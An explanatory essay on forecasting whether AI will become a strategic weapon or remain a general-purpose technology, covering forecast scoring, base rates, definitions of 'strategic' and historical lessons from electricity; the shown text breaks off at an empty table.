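# Forecasting Whether AI Will Become a Strategic Weapon, and How Comparable Long-Range Forecasts Have Fared

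## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will become a strategic weapon, as nuclear weapons did after 1945. A strategic weapon can directly threaten a state's survival, core assets or ability to wage war, without first defeating its forces in the field. The main alternative is that AI will be a general-purpose technology, like electricity. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads across most of an economy and needs complementary inventions to take full effect, so it changes military power slowly. Choosing between these two possibilities requires a long-range forecast, meaning one that looks ten or more years ahead.

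Sceptics doubt that anyone can make such a forecast well, because small disturbances compound in politics, as in weather, until an observer can no longer predict much from the starting conditions. Others expect some outcomes to be predictable, especially where things change slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, tested both views using forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 and that came due by 2022. Such evidence is rare. Most arguments on the question are anecdotal, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, with one side listing forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and the other listing embarrassing failures. The US grantmaker searched for systematic studies of how old long-range forecasts had turned out and found a few, but all were hard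 to learn from because of problems such as forecasts that were too vague to judge or were made without any stated degree of confidence.

### Who makes these forecasts, and what rests on them

Intelligence agencies and defence ministries have been making long-range forecasts the longest. Every four years from 1997, the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, which looked two decades ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group that wrote it, as Axios reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Her office, ODNI, argued in its *Fact Sheet* that the draft 2025 edition broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according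 to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. On either account, official forecasters answer to readers who care about more than accuracy.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks out to 2055. It starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible, yet successive editions have informed the country's national security strategies and defence reviews. NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* looks ahead twenty years.

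Outside government, academics and think tanks argue over the nuclear comparison directly. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and the research organisation RAND commissioned papers for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) on how a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) relates to the nuclear revolution. Forecasting tournaments instead collect numerical forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on questions resolved within about a year. AI laboratories also make forecasts. They can see their unreleased systems, which outsiders cannot, and they have a commercial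 interest in what the public believes.

Expensive decisions depend on the answer. Export controls on advanced chips cost the exporting country sales now and are worthwhile only if the lead they protect turns out to matter. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* reports that the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment stresses keeping the lead in AI and chip manufacturing. Governments find it easiest to agree on arms limits before anyone holds the weapon, which is also when they know least about what to limit. A defence ministry that orders a submarine this year is relying on a forecast of what will threaten submarines in the 2050s.

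*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to act, which depended in part on how each of them defined AGI. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

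### Probabilities, scenarios and warnings

Statements about the future of AI come in three kinds, and a single document may contain all of them.

A probability can be scored only if it comes with a date. Tetlock and colleagues analysed surveys in which experts gave the probability that a named country would, within 5, 10 or 25 years, officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. The outcomes were known by 2022, so the forecasts could be scored.

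A scenario describes one way things might go. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, written to help UK officials test their policies. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office gave no likelihoods and deliberately left out any UK government response.

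The five scenarios should not be read as equally likely futures, as the way the office built its first set in 2023 shows. Staff took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, without voting on which were most probable. The scenarios also overlap, so any probabilities attached to them would not have to add up to one.

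The same office also makes some actual predictions, such as that AI systems will "likely" operate with more autonomy by 2030 than they do now. That prediction can be checked only loosely because, as Open Philanthropy points out, people use words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence.

A warning is meant to change the outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence said an earlier edition of its trends report was meant to encourage better strategic choices "to shape the future". The workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* ended with a call for governments to prepare for a full range of developments, including AGI or something beyond it within five years. Warnings are hard to judge afterwards. If one works, the disaster doesn't happen and the person who gave it looks foolish. But someone who gave a bad warning can also claim to have prevented the disaster.

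A partial remedy is to split the warning into two probabilities, one for the event if governments do nothing and one if they act. Only the one whose condition is met can then be scored. The Government Office for Science states a condition but no probability when it finds that AI could cause serious, potentially existential harm "without government intervention".

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that.

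Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Suppose an analyst thinks an attack has a 30% chance but says 60%, because a missed danger would be more embarrassing than a false alarm. Given the analyst's own beliefs, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Saying 30% would give a better expected score of 0.21.

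A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of all the events given a 20% chance occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The difference can be seen in an example with four forecasters and ten imaginary countries, exactly one of which will build nuclear weapons in the next 25 years.

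| Forecaster | Probability for the country that builds them | Probability for each of the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every country the average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Singles out the right country | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Sees danger everywhere | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.226 |
| Predicts no change | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

The forecaster who gives every country the average probability of acquiring nuclear weapons is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which country to watch. The forecaster who overestimates the risk everywhere ranks the right country highest, but also expects four or five additional nuclear powers that never appear, and so scores worse than the one who predicted no new nuclear powers.

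Tetlock and colleagues separate the two skills with an identity:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whatever the forecasts were. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. The forecaster who singled out the right country and the one who saw danger everywhere both have a resolution of 0.09, the maximum in this example, because both completely separated that country from the other nine. Their scores differ only because of calibration.

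Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but the AI question has only one outcome. Whether or not AI has become a strategic weapon by 2050, the result cannot show whether 20% or 40% was the right probability to give in 2026. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about nuclear war. No nuclear war happened between 1997 and 2022, but the true yearly risk could have been 5%, or a billion times smaller. At a steady 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without one is about 28%, so the absence of war alone does not rule that figure out. Any reason to trust a forecaster's probability on AI therefore has to come largely from other questions whose outcomes are already known.

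### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often the event occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and choosing them can affect the forecast more than any later reasoning.

In the nuclear surveys, the base rate depends on which countries are included. Tetlock and colleagues asked mainly about countries with a current or abandoned weapons programme, or an obvious capacity to start one. Over 25 years, 5 of their 42 questions ended in a change of nuclear status, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 states in both surveys, the same five changes would have given a base rate of just over 1%. The 12% figure is the better starting point for a country already under suspicion, and the 1% figure is better for a country chosen at random.

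There is no agreed list of past technologies to compare AI with. A forecaster who compares it to the atomic bomb will start with a high probability that it becomes a strategic weapon, and one who compares it to steam engines and electricity will start with a low one, before either has looked at any evidence about AI. Much of the disagreement between experts is already present at this step.

### How risk adds up over the years

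Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at least once within a period. If the risk in any one year is p and the period lasts T years, then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If an event has probability p each year, the chance of avoiding it in one year is 1 − p. Raising that to the power T gives the chance of avoiding it for T years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that it happens at least once. A risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years, 22% over twenty-five and 63.4% over a century. It is a mistake to add up the yearly risks, which gives 100% for the century, or to carry the yearly figure forward unchanged, which gives 1%.

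The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual one, which helps when comparing forecasts with different deadlines. A 20% chance over 25 years is equivalent to about 0.9% a year. A 20% chance over the next ten years is equivalent to about 2.2% a year, more than twice as high.

All of this assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is safe for AI. The risk might climb as systems improve, or fall as states build defences. A forecaster also may not know whether AI can become a strategic weapon at all, in which case the years are not independent, because each uneventful year is some evidence that it cannot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it cannot, and that if it can, the chance of it happening is 2% a year. The risk in the first year is then 1%, as before, but the risk over a century is 43%, not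 the 63% that a constant 1% a year would give, and it can never exceed 50%.

### Why "nothing will change" is hard to beat

In most decades most states do not acquire a new kind of strategic weapon, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will nearly always be right. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0 scores exactly the base rate. If 12% of the events happen, that is 0.12. A forecaster who knew the base rate beforehand and gave every event 12% would score 0.106. If only 1% of the events happen, knowing the base rate improves the score only from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

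A low Brier score on rare events does not prove skill. Open Philanthropy notes that anyone can look accurate by sticking to easy questions, or look perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to coin tosses. A fair test compares the forecasts with a simple baseline on the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues used one baseline that always predicted no change and another that always gave the base rate for the period. The second had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that no one could have known in 1988 or 1997. For a quantity that changes every year, such as spending on AI, the sensible baseline is a continuation of the trend.

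The no-change forecaster does badly only when a rare change happens, which is when accuracy matters most, and even then the Brier score penalizes the miss only mildly. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is harsher. It is 2.3 for the 10% forecast, 4.6 for the 1% forecast, and infinite for a forecast of zero. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it where the aim is to keep forecasters from missing cataclysms. If nothing happens, the logarithmic penalty for having taken the danger seriously is small, about 0.11 for the 10% forecast against 0.01 for the 1% forecast.

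## Deciding what would count as a strategic weapon

A forecast's score means little if the forecaster and the judge have different events in mind. This happens easily with the word "strategic", which soldiers, treaty negotiators and economists use to mean different things.

### What makes a weapon strategic

The US Department of Defense distinguishes strategic from tactical use mainly by target. Under its dictionary definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, a strategic mission aims to wear down an enemy's capacity and will to make war by striking its factories, raw materials, power systems, transport and communications. Tactical use is against opposing forces and their supporting installations, in missions of limited scope and usually within the area of the fighting. The distinction is older than the long-range missile. A 1956 US Air Force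 dictionary, cited in a linguistics mailing-list discussion called *strategic v. tactical*, already applied the word "strategic" to action against an enemy's war-making capacity.

Classifying weapons by range often gives a different answer. During the Cold War, each superpower called a weapon strategic if it could reach the other's territory from its own. NTI's *tactical nuclear weapons* puts the usual range limits for tactical weapons at 500 km for land-based missiles and 600 km for weapons launched from aircraft or ships. Some early Soviet submarine missiles had a range of only about 500 miles but still counted as strategic, because the submarines patrolled close to the American coast. The United States called its own sea-launched cruise missiles nonstrategic, although ships near the Soviet border could have used them to destroy many of the same targets as its strategic forces. France avoids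 the problem by classifying all its deployed nuclear weapons as strategic.

Arms-control negotiators defined strategic weapons by listing them. From the SALT agreements of the 1970s to the New START treaty of 2010, the limits covered intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, and everything else became "nonstrategic" by default. A list works for counting launchers, but it doesn't help decide whether a technology that no treaty mentions is strategic.

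"Strategic" also has a political sense. A later Defense Department dictionary, which Wilton (2012) quotes in the same mailing-list discussion, describes the "strategic level of war" as the level at which a nation sets its security objectives and uses its resources to reach them. Defense Secretary James Mattis meant consequences at that level when he told Congress in 2018 that any nuclear weapon "used any time is a strategic game changer".

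A single weapon can be strategic in some of these senses and not in others. In 2018 the United States planned a low-yield warhead for its submarine-launched missiles. The missile has intercontinental range and counts under New START, while the warhead has the small yield once typical of battlefield weapons. If a president fired one at a tank column, the target would be tactical, but the effect would still be strategic by Mattis's standard.

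The strategist Colin Gray thought the category of strategic weapons was confused. *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (Gray, 2001) argues that all weapons have strategic effect and that people who misuse the adjective are mixing up means and ends. In a foreword to Combat Studies Institute Press' *On Strategy* (2020), Gray added that the use of any weapon is tactical and only its consequences can be strategic. This is a useful warning against inferring a weapon's strategic importance from its technical specifications. It doesn't work as a rule for forecasting, because it classifies a weapon only after someone has used it or threatened to. Gray did allow that a military technology of unusual competence may have a "strategic quality".

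*What is 'Strategic'?* (Meierding, Larsen and Wirtz, 2024) proposes five tests instead. An operation is strategic if it involves the entire defence establishment, tries to achieve the war's objectives directly, depends on critical timing, has no geographical limits and aims at transformative results. These tests suit operations better than weapons, because the same weapon can be used in both strategic and non-strategic operations. In 1944, for example, American air officers objected when commanders diverted long-range bombers from strategic attacks on German industry to isolating the Normandy beaches.

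For a forecast, the most workable definition of a strategic weapon remains one that can threaten a state directly, without first defeating its forces, because this covers both what the weapon targets and what it does. The definition doesn't depend on range, so computer code can qualify as well as a missile. It also doesn't depend on the owner's purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. It requires only the ability to threaten, because a weapon may change how states behave for decades without anyone firing it.

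### The argument that AI is not a weapon

The rival view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, a concept the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Such a technology improves steadily, has many uses and needs complementary inventions. For example, the steam turbine, which arrived about a decade after the dynamo, was crucial to the spread of electricity through manufacturing, according to Ding and Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020).

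General-purpose technologies have a broader range of uses than dual-use ones. Horowitz's *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* gives satellite positioning as an example of a dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, and stealth as an example of a purely military one. AI has broader uses than either, from recommending films to detecting missile launches.

The same political scientist made the best-known statement of the case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), where he argued that AI is much more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than like a weapon. Missiles exist to damage targets and railways to move things, but electricity is an "enabling" technology used in many others. Horowitz grouped AI with electricity because the same basic task, identifying images quickly, can be used to tag holiday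 photographs and to sort video from military drones. He expected armed forces to use AI to steer vehicles without a human operator, interpret information and help commanders manage battles. The effect on the balance of power would depend on how well they reorganised to use it. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a way to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and overtook the British.

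Horowitz limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as playing the board game Go. In 2018 these seemed the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. That premise has already failed. By early 2026 the US military was reportedly using Claude, a general chatbot from the company Anthropic, to combine intelligence and help generate thousands of targeting recommendations in the war with Iran, according to Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek, in *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?*

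Horowitz and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is "not a weapon at all". They argue that it differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has far more uses. It has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, since chips can be smuggled and better algorithms can partly replace them. And its value rises continuously with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state has one. They make a possible exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

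In 2026 Lonergan repeated that AI is "not actually a weapon" and added that it is not a single technology, so general claims about its effect on war are unreliable. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) likewise describes AI as a general-purpose technology that improves perception, prediction and decision-making, rather than a single new weapon. Most scholars of AI governance share this view, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), although they accept that a broad technology race could include an arms race in military applications. Others disagree, including *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies.

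Much of this argument compares things of different scope. Horowitz and Kahn themselves point out that splitting the atom is not inherently a weapon. People use fission in power stations as well as in bombs. The proper counterpart of the bomb is a particular AI system, or a weapon that cannot work without one. AI as a whole can be a general-purpose technology while one of its products is a strategic weapon. Ding and Dafoe similarly leave open whether "strategic" should describe a single innovation, a class of techniques or an entire sector.

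Continuous improvement can still lead to a sudden strategic change. The chance of detecting a submarine may rise by a few percentage points a year, but at some point the state that relies on it will stop trusting it to stay hidden.

### Vital to national power without being a weapon

Oil has decided campaigns, yet nobody would call it a weapon in the ordinary sense. Ding and Dafoe's theory covers goods of this kind. They call an asset strategic if it needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because private firms and separate branches of the armed forces will not manage it well enough by themselves. They summarise the theory in a formula:

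Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. "Nationalization" here means how far the externality affects one nation and not its rivals. It does not refer to public ownership.

Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it involves no externality that needs state attention. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building, would be extremely hard for a competitor to match, but any benefits will spread across countries, so it scores low on nationalization.

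Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic. A cumulative externality arises when early leaders gain experience and scale that others struggle to match, as in aircraft engines. An infrastructure externality arises when benefits spill over to the whole economy or military, and no single user has enough reason to pay for them. Germany's navy, for example, began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not share it with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. A dependency externality arises when an adversary could cut off supply. In the First World War, Britain cut off Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives.

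AI has all three, in their view, and the infrastructure kind matters most. They also attach dates to their examples because an asset can lose its strategic status as rivals catch up. Steel, for example, is no longer strategic. Anyone forecasting that AI will be a strategic asset in 2050 therefore needs to explain why it won't have lost that status by then.

### Three claims that forecasts run together

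A forecast that AI "will be strategic" may contain any of three claims, and the essays by Lonergan and colleagues include an example of each.

Claim (a) is that an AI system itself produces strategic effects, for instance through a cyber attack. An attack would show this if it disabled something the target state needs to survive or fight, such as most of its electricity grid for several weeks, without the attacker first defeating its forces. It would also have to be an attack that the same attackers could not have carried out with older tools. A demonstration that frightened a government into a major concession would count as well. The reports that China used AI to automate the steps of a cyber operation do not meet this standard, because the alarm they caused was about espionage, which steals information without disabling infrastructure.

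Claim (b) is that AI alters existing strategic weapons, chiefly nuclear forces. Some observers warn that China is developing a network of AI-powered sensors that would make the ocean "transparent" and leave American submarines unable to hide. Several nuclear powers rely mainly on missile submarines for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A navy that learned to track these submarines would probably keep it secret, so evidence is more likely to come from the other side's behaviour. A state might move warheads from submarines to mobile land-based missiles, or greatly enlarge its arsenal, and its officials might cite AI-assisted tracking as the reason. Changes to nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces) would also count if they altered how soon or how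 reliably a state could launch, but buying AI software for a nuclear headquarters would not be enough.

Claim (c) is that AI raises national power generally, by making a country richer and its institutions more capable. The evidence would be that countries that adopted AI widely remained more productive across many industries than similar countries that did not, and that their armed forces could do more for the same money. Control of the inputs to AI could add to that power. Godek argues that US and Chinese dominance in algorithms, data and computing power will give the two countries leverage over the rest. A concession that either country won by threatening to withhold computing power would support claim (c), even if no AI system had attacked anything.

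Speeches are poor evidence for any of these three claims. For example, Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world is compatible with all of them.

Only claim (a) would make AI a strategic weapon in the strict sense, though claim (b) could be just as dangerous. The three claims may also have very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to claim (a), 30% to claim (b) and 85% to claim (c). The chance that at least one of (a) and (b) comes true is between 30% and 40%, depending on how much they overlap, and the chance that at least one of the three comes true is 85% or more. If someone asks this forecaster whether AI will be "strategic", the forecaster could honestly answer 10%, 35% or 90%, depending on which claims the word covers.

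### Testing the definitions on older cases

The table applies the same tests to five older cases. In the last column, the entries for oil and electricity come from Ding and Dafoe, and the others are based on their formula.

| Case | (a) Strategic effects of its own | (b) Alters existing strategic weapons | (c) Raises national power generally | General-purpose technology | Strategic asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
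| Nuclear missile | Yes | Yes: far less warning than a bomber gives | No | No | Hard case |
| Interwar bomber | Hard case | No | No | No | Doubtful: several powers could build it |
| Cyber weapons | Hard case | Hard case | No | No, though computing is | Doubtful: others can copy the code |
| Oil | Hard case | Only as fuel | Yes | No, though the combustion engine is | Yes |
| Electricity | No | Only as a component | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1890 to 1920 |

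The interwar bomber was intended as a strategic weapon. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet wanted to use it to sever the link between a country's leaders and its people, and the American Billy Mitchell wanted to use it to paralyse an army by destroying its supply and communications. That bombers could do these things was a forecast that nobody could check before the next major war. Someone judging in 1935 could have counted the bomber as strategic based on its intended targets, but would not have known whether it could achieve the intended effects.

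Cyber weapons can reach power grids and communications anywhere, which meets the definition's requirement about targets. Their effect is harder to judge, because defenders can often repair the damage and close the flaw that let the attacker in. An attack on nuclear command and control would support claim (b), but outsiders could not tell beforehand whether it would work. Theory has been little help, since Gray found plenty of technical writing on cyber power but found the strategic writing sparse and poor.

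Oil is a hard case because of embargoes. Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its armed forces. The embargo threatened Japan's ability to wage war, and did so without a battle, so it meets every part of the definition except the word "weapon". An embargo withholds a good and works only while the target cannot buy it elsewhere. Export controls on AI chips work the same way. A forecaster who counted these controls as strategic weapons would call AI a strategic weapon because of a trade restriction.

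Ding and Dafoe's theory of strategic assets is about where governments should direct more attention. They note that nuclear weapons may score low on externality because states already give them all the attention they need, which makes nuclear missiles doubtful strategic assets. By their formula, electricity in 1900 could rank above the hydrogen bomb. So the claim that AI is a strategic asset is no evidence that it is a strategic weapon.

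### Is the distinction only verbal?

In 2040, a state could use swarms of cheap AI-guided drones to destroy its neighbour's army and seize a border province, while leaving the neighbour's cities, power grid and long-range missiles intact. Under the Defense Department's definition, the drones would be tactical because they attacked forces in the field. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) defines a weapon by its ability to shift the economics of conflict, and argues that a small model guiding cheap munitions can have more strategic impact than a far more powerful general one. Under that definition, the drones' software would be a strategic weapon. A forecaster who had foreseen every detail and given "AI becomes a strategic weapon" a 95% chance would get a Brier score of 0.90 under the Defense Department's definition and 0.0025 under the paper's.

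The objection that this dispute is only about a word is partly right. If two people assign the same probabilities to claims (a), (b) and (c) and differ only over what to call the result, they don't disagree about the forecast. They would do better to state the three probabilities and drop the term "strategic weapon".

Meierding and colleagues point out, however, that calling something strategic empowers the state to intervene, and sometimes compels it to. In 1986 the US government designated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Yet as Ding and Dafoe show, many of the tools were standard models that no single country dominated, and the real dependence was in a few specialised products, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making the United States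 less dependent on Japan.

The two labels for AI also imply different predictions and sometimes conflicting policies. Treating AI as a strategic weapon suggests keeping it from rivals. Horowitz and Kahn think this will work only if suppliers control something nobody else can obtain. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the advantage goes to whoever adopts it best, and a government that focuses on keeping it from others may neglect the training and reorganisation its own forces need. Choosing a label does not settle which policy is better, because that depends partly on how fast AI spreads and how much a short lead is worth.

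## Reasoning from earlier general-purpose technologies

The case for slow change rests mostly on history, especially the history of electricity. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) traced how armed forces adopted electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They concluded that a general-purpose technology affects military power through many separate improvements and through the productivity of the whole economy, and that the largest effects take decades. Countries whose civilian industry is already strong in the technology gain the most.

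### How electricity changed armed forces

People at the time expected electrical weapons. In 1891 the inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. In 1911 an American magazine imagined the wars of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. No such weapon appeared, but armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War, and electrical range finders and communications let the new dreadnought battleships control their heavy guns centrally and hit targets at long range. Ding and Dafoe think the military effects of any general-purpose technology are hard to foresee because many of its uses depend on further inventions.

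The indirect effect came through factories. Once each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers could standardise their work and enlarge their plants, which made mass production possible. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe also cite Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that states with more productive economies fought more effectively.

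All this took a long time, as the dates show.

| Use of electricity | Invention or discovery behind it | First use by armed forces | Wide effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for American factories | Dynamo (1866), transformer (1886) | Does not apply | 1920s |
| Naval radio | Radio waves (1888) | British fleet, 1900 | About 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | Radio waves (1888) | 1916–1918 | Late 1930s |
| Radar | Reflection of radio waves (1888) | 1930s | Second World War |

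Much of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Armed forces had to compete for electricians because civilian uses of electricity far outnumbered military ones. Civilian demand also shaped investment and technical standards. Until 1898 the US military preferred direct current for its coastal forts. It then moved towards the alternating current that civilian companies used, because maintaining separate systems cost too much.

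To test how much this dependence matters, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. To check whether general backwardness explained this failure, Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 before the war, some as good as any abroad. A small group of specialists could master submarines, but electrification required skilled people throughout the armed forces and industry.

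The comparison is clever but covers only two countries. Industrial weakness also held back Russia's submarines, because Russia depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines.

Ding and Dafoe then apply the electrical timetable to AI. They date the current wave from the breakthroughs in deep learning in the early 2010s, so a lag of four decades would last until around the 2050s. They think people who forecast a military transformation within 10 to 20 years confuse rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption. But the 2050s date depends on which events mark the start and end of the lag. The four decades run from the major electrical inventions to the take-off in American industry, whereas Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about 75 years after the dynamo. A lag of that length would put the end of AI's military transformation in the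 late 2080s.

### Adopting a technology or inventing it

Ding extended the argument to the rise and fall of great powers in a 2024 book, which he debated with reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). In the book, Ding argues against "leading-sector" theory, which holds that a country overtakes its rivals by dominating invention in a few fast-growing new industries. Under his diffusion theory, a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology fastest across its whole economy, even if the technology was invented elsewhere, and this requires many competent engineers more than it requires star scientists.

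Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its manufacturing. According to leading-sector theory, Japan's lead in consumer electronics in the 1980s should have made it the leading economy, but the United States adopted computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

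David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation, that Japan fell short of the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures support his point, but they don't rule out population as the reason Japan fell short. With about half as many people, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the United States in total.

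A forecaster applying leading-sector theory to AI would watch which country builds the best model, while one applying diffusion theory would watch how many companies and military units have people who can put an ordinary model to work. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China on the second measure, and that American policymakers worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking out.

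Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding points to Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many technical fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This could identify a broad technology early, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how long adoption will take.

### AI as "normal technology"

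The best-known current statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but took time to spread. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

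Their argument separates four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan gave an example of each in a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last stage, adaptation, might bring extremely personalised software. Even if inventions arrive very quickly, the later stages can delay their effects.

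Narayanan described one such hold-up in a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. AI now writes most software code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, including checking it and being accountable for it. If AI reduced the writing time to zero and changed nothing else, each engineer could produce at most one and a half times as much. But if AI did half of the deciding and delivering too, output would triple, and if it did 90% of that work, output would rise fifteenfold. The argument depends on people continuing to do most of the deciding and delivering. Narayanan expects them to, because someone has to be accountable. Mounk asked whether companies designed around AI might hand over much of it within three to ten years.

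In another essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb immediately affected world politics. They expect no comparable moment for AGI, because its effects would still depend on slow adoption.

They have since restated the thesis without changing the timescale. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that even an AI able to improve its own design would face external limits, such as regulation. They conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. By November 2026 they took that possibility seriously enough to study it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that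 will measure both progress towards self-improvement and the pace of adoption. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

### What slow diffusion predicts

None of these authors forecasts claims (a), (b) and (c) separately, so the table gives the outcomes that follow most naturally from their reasoning.

| Claim | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
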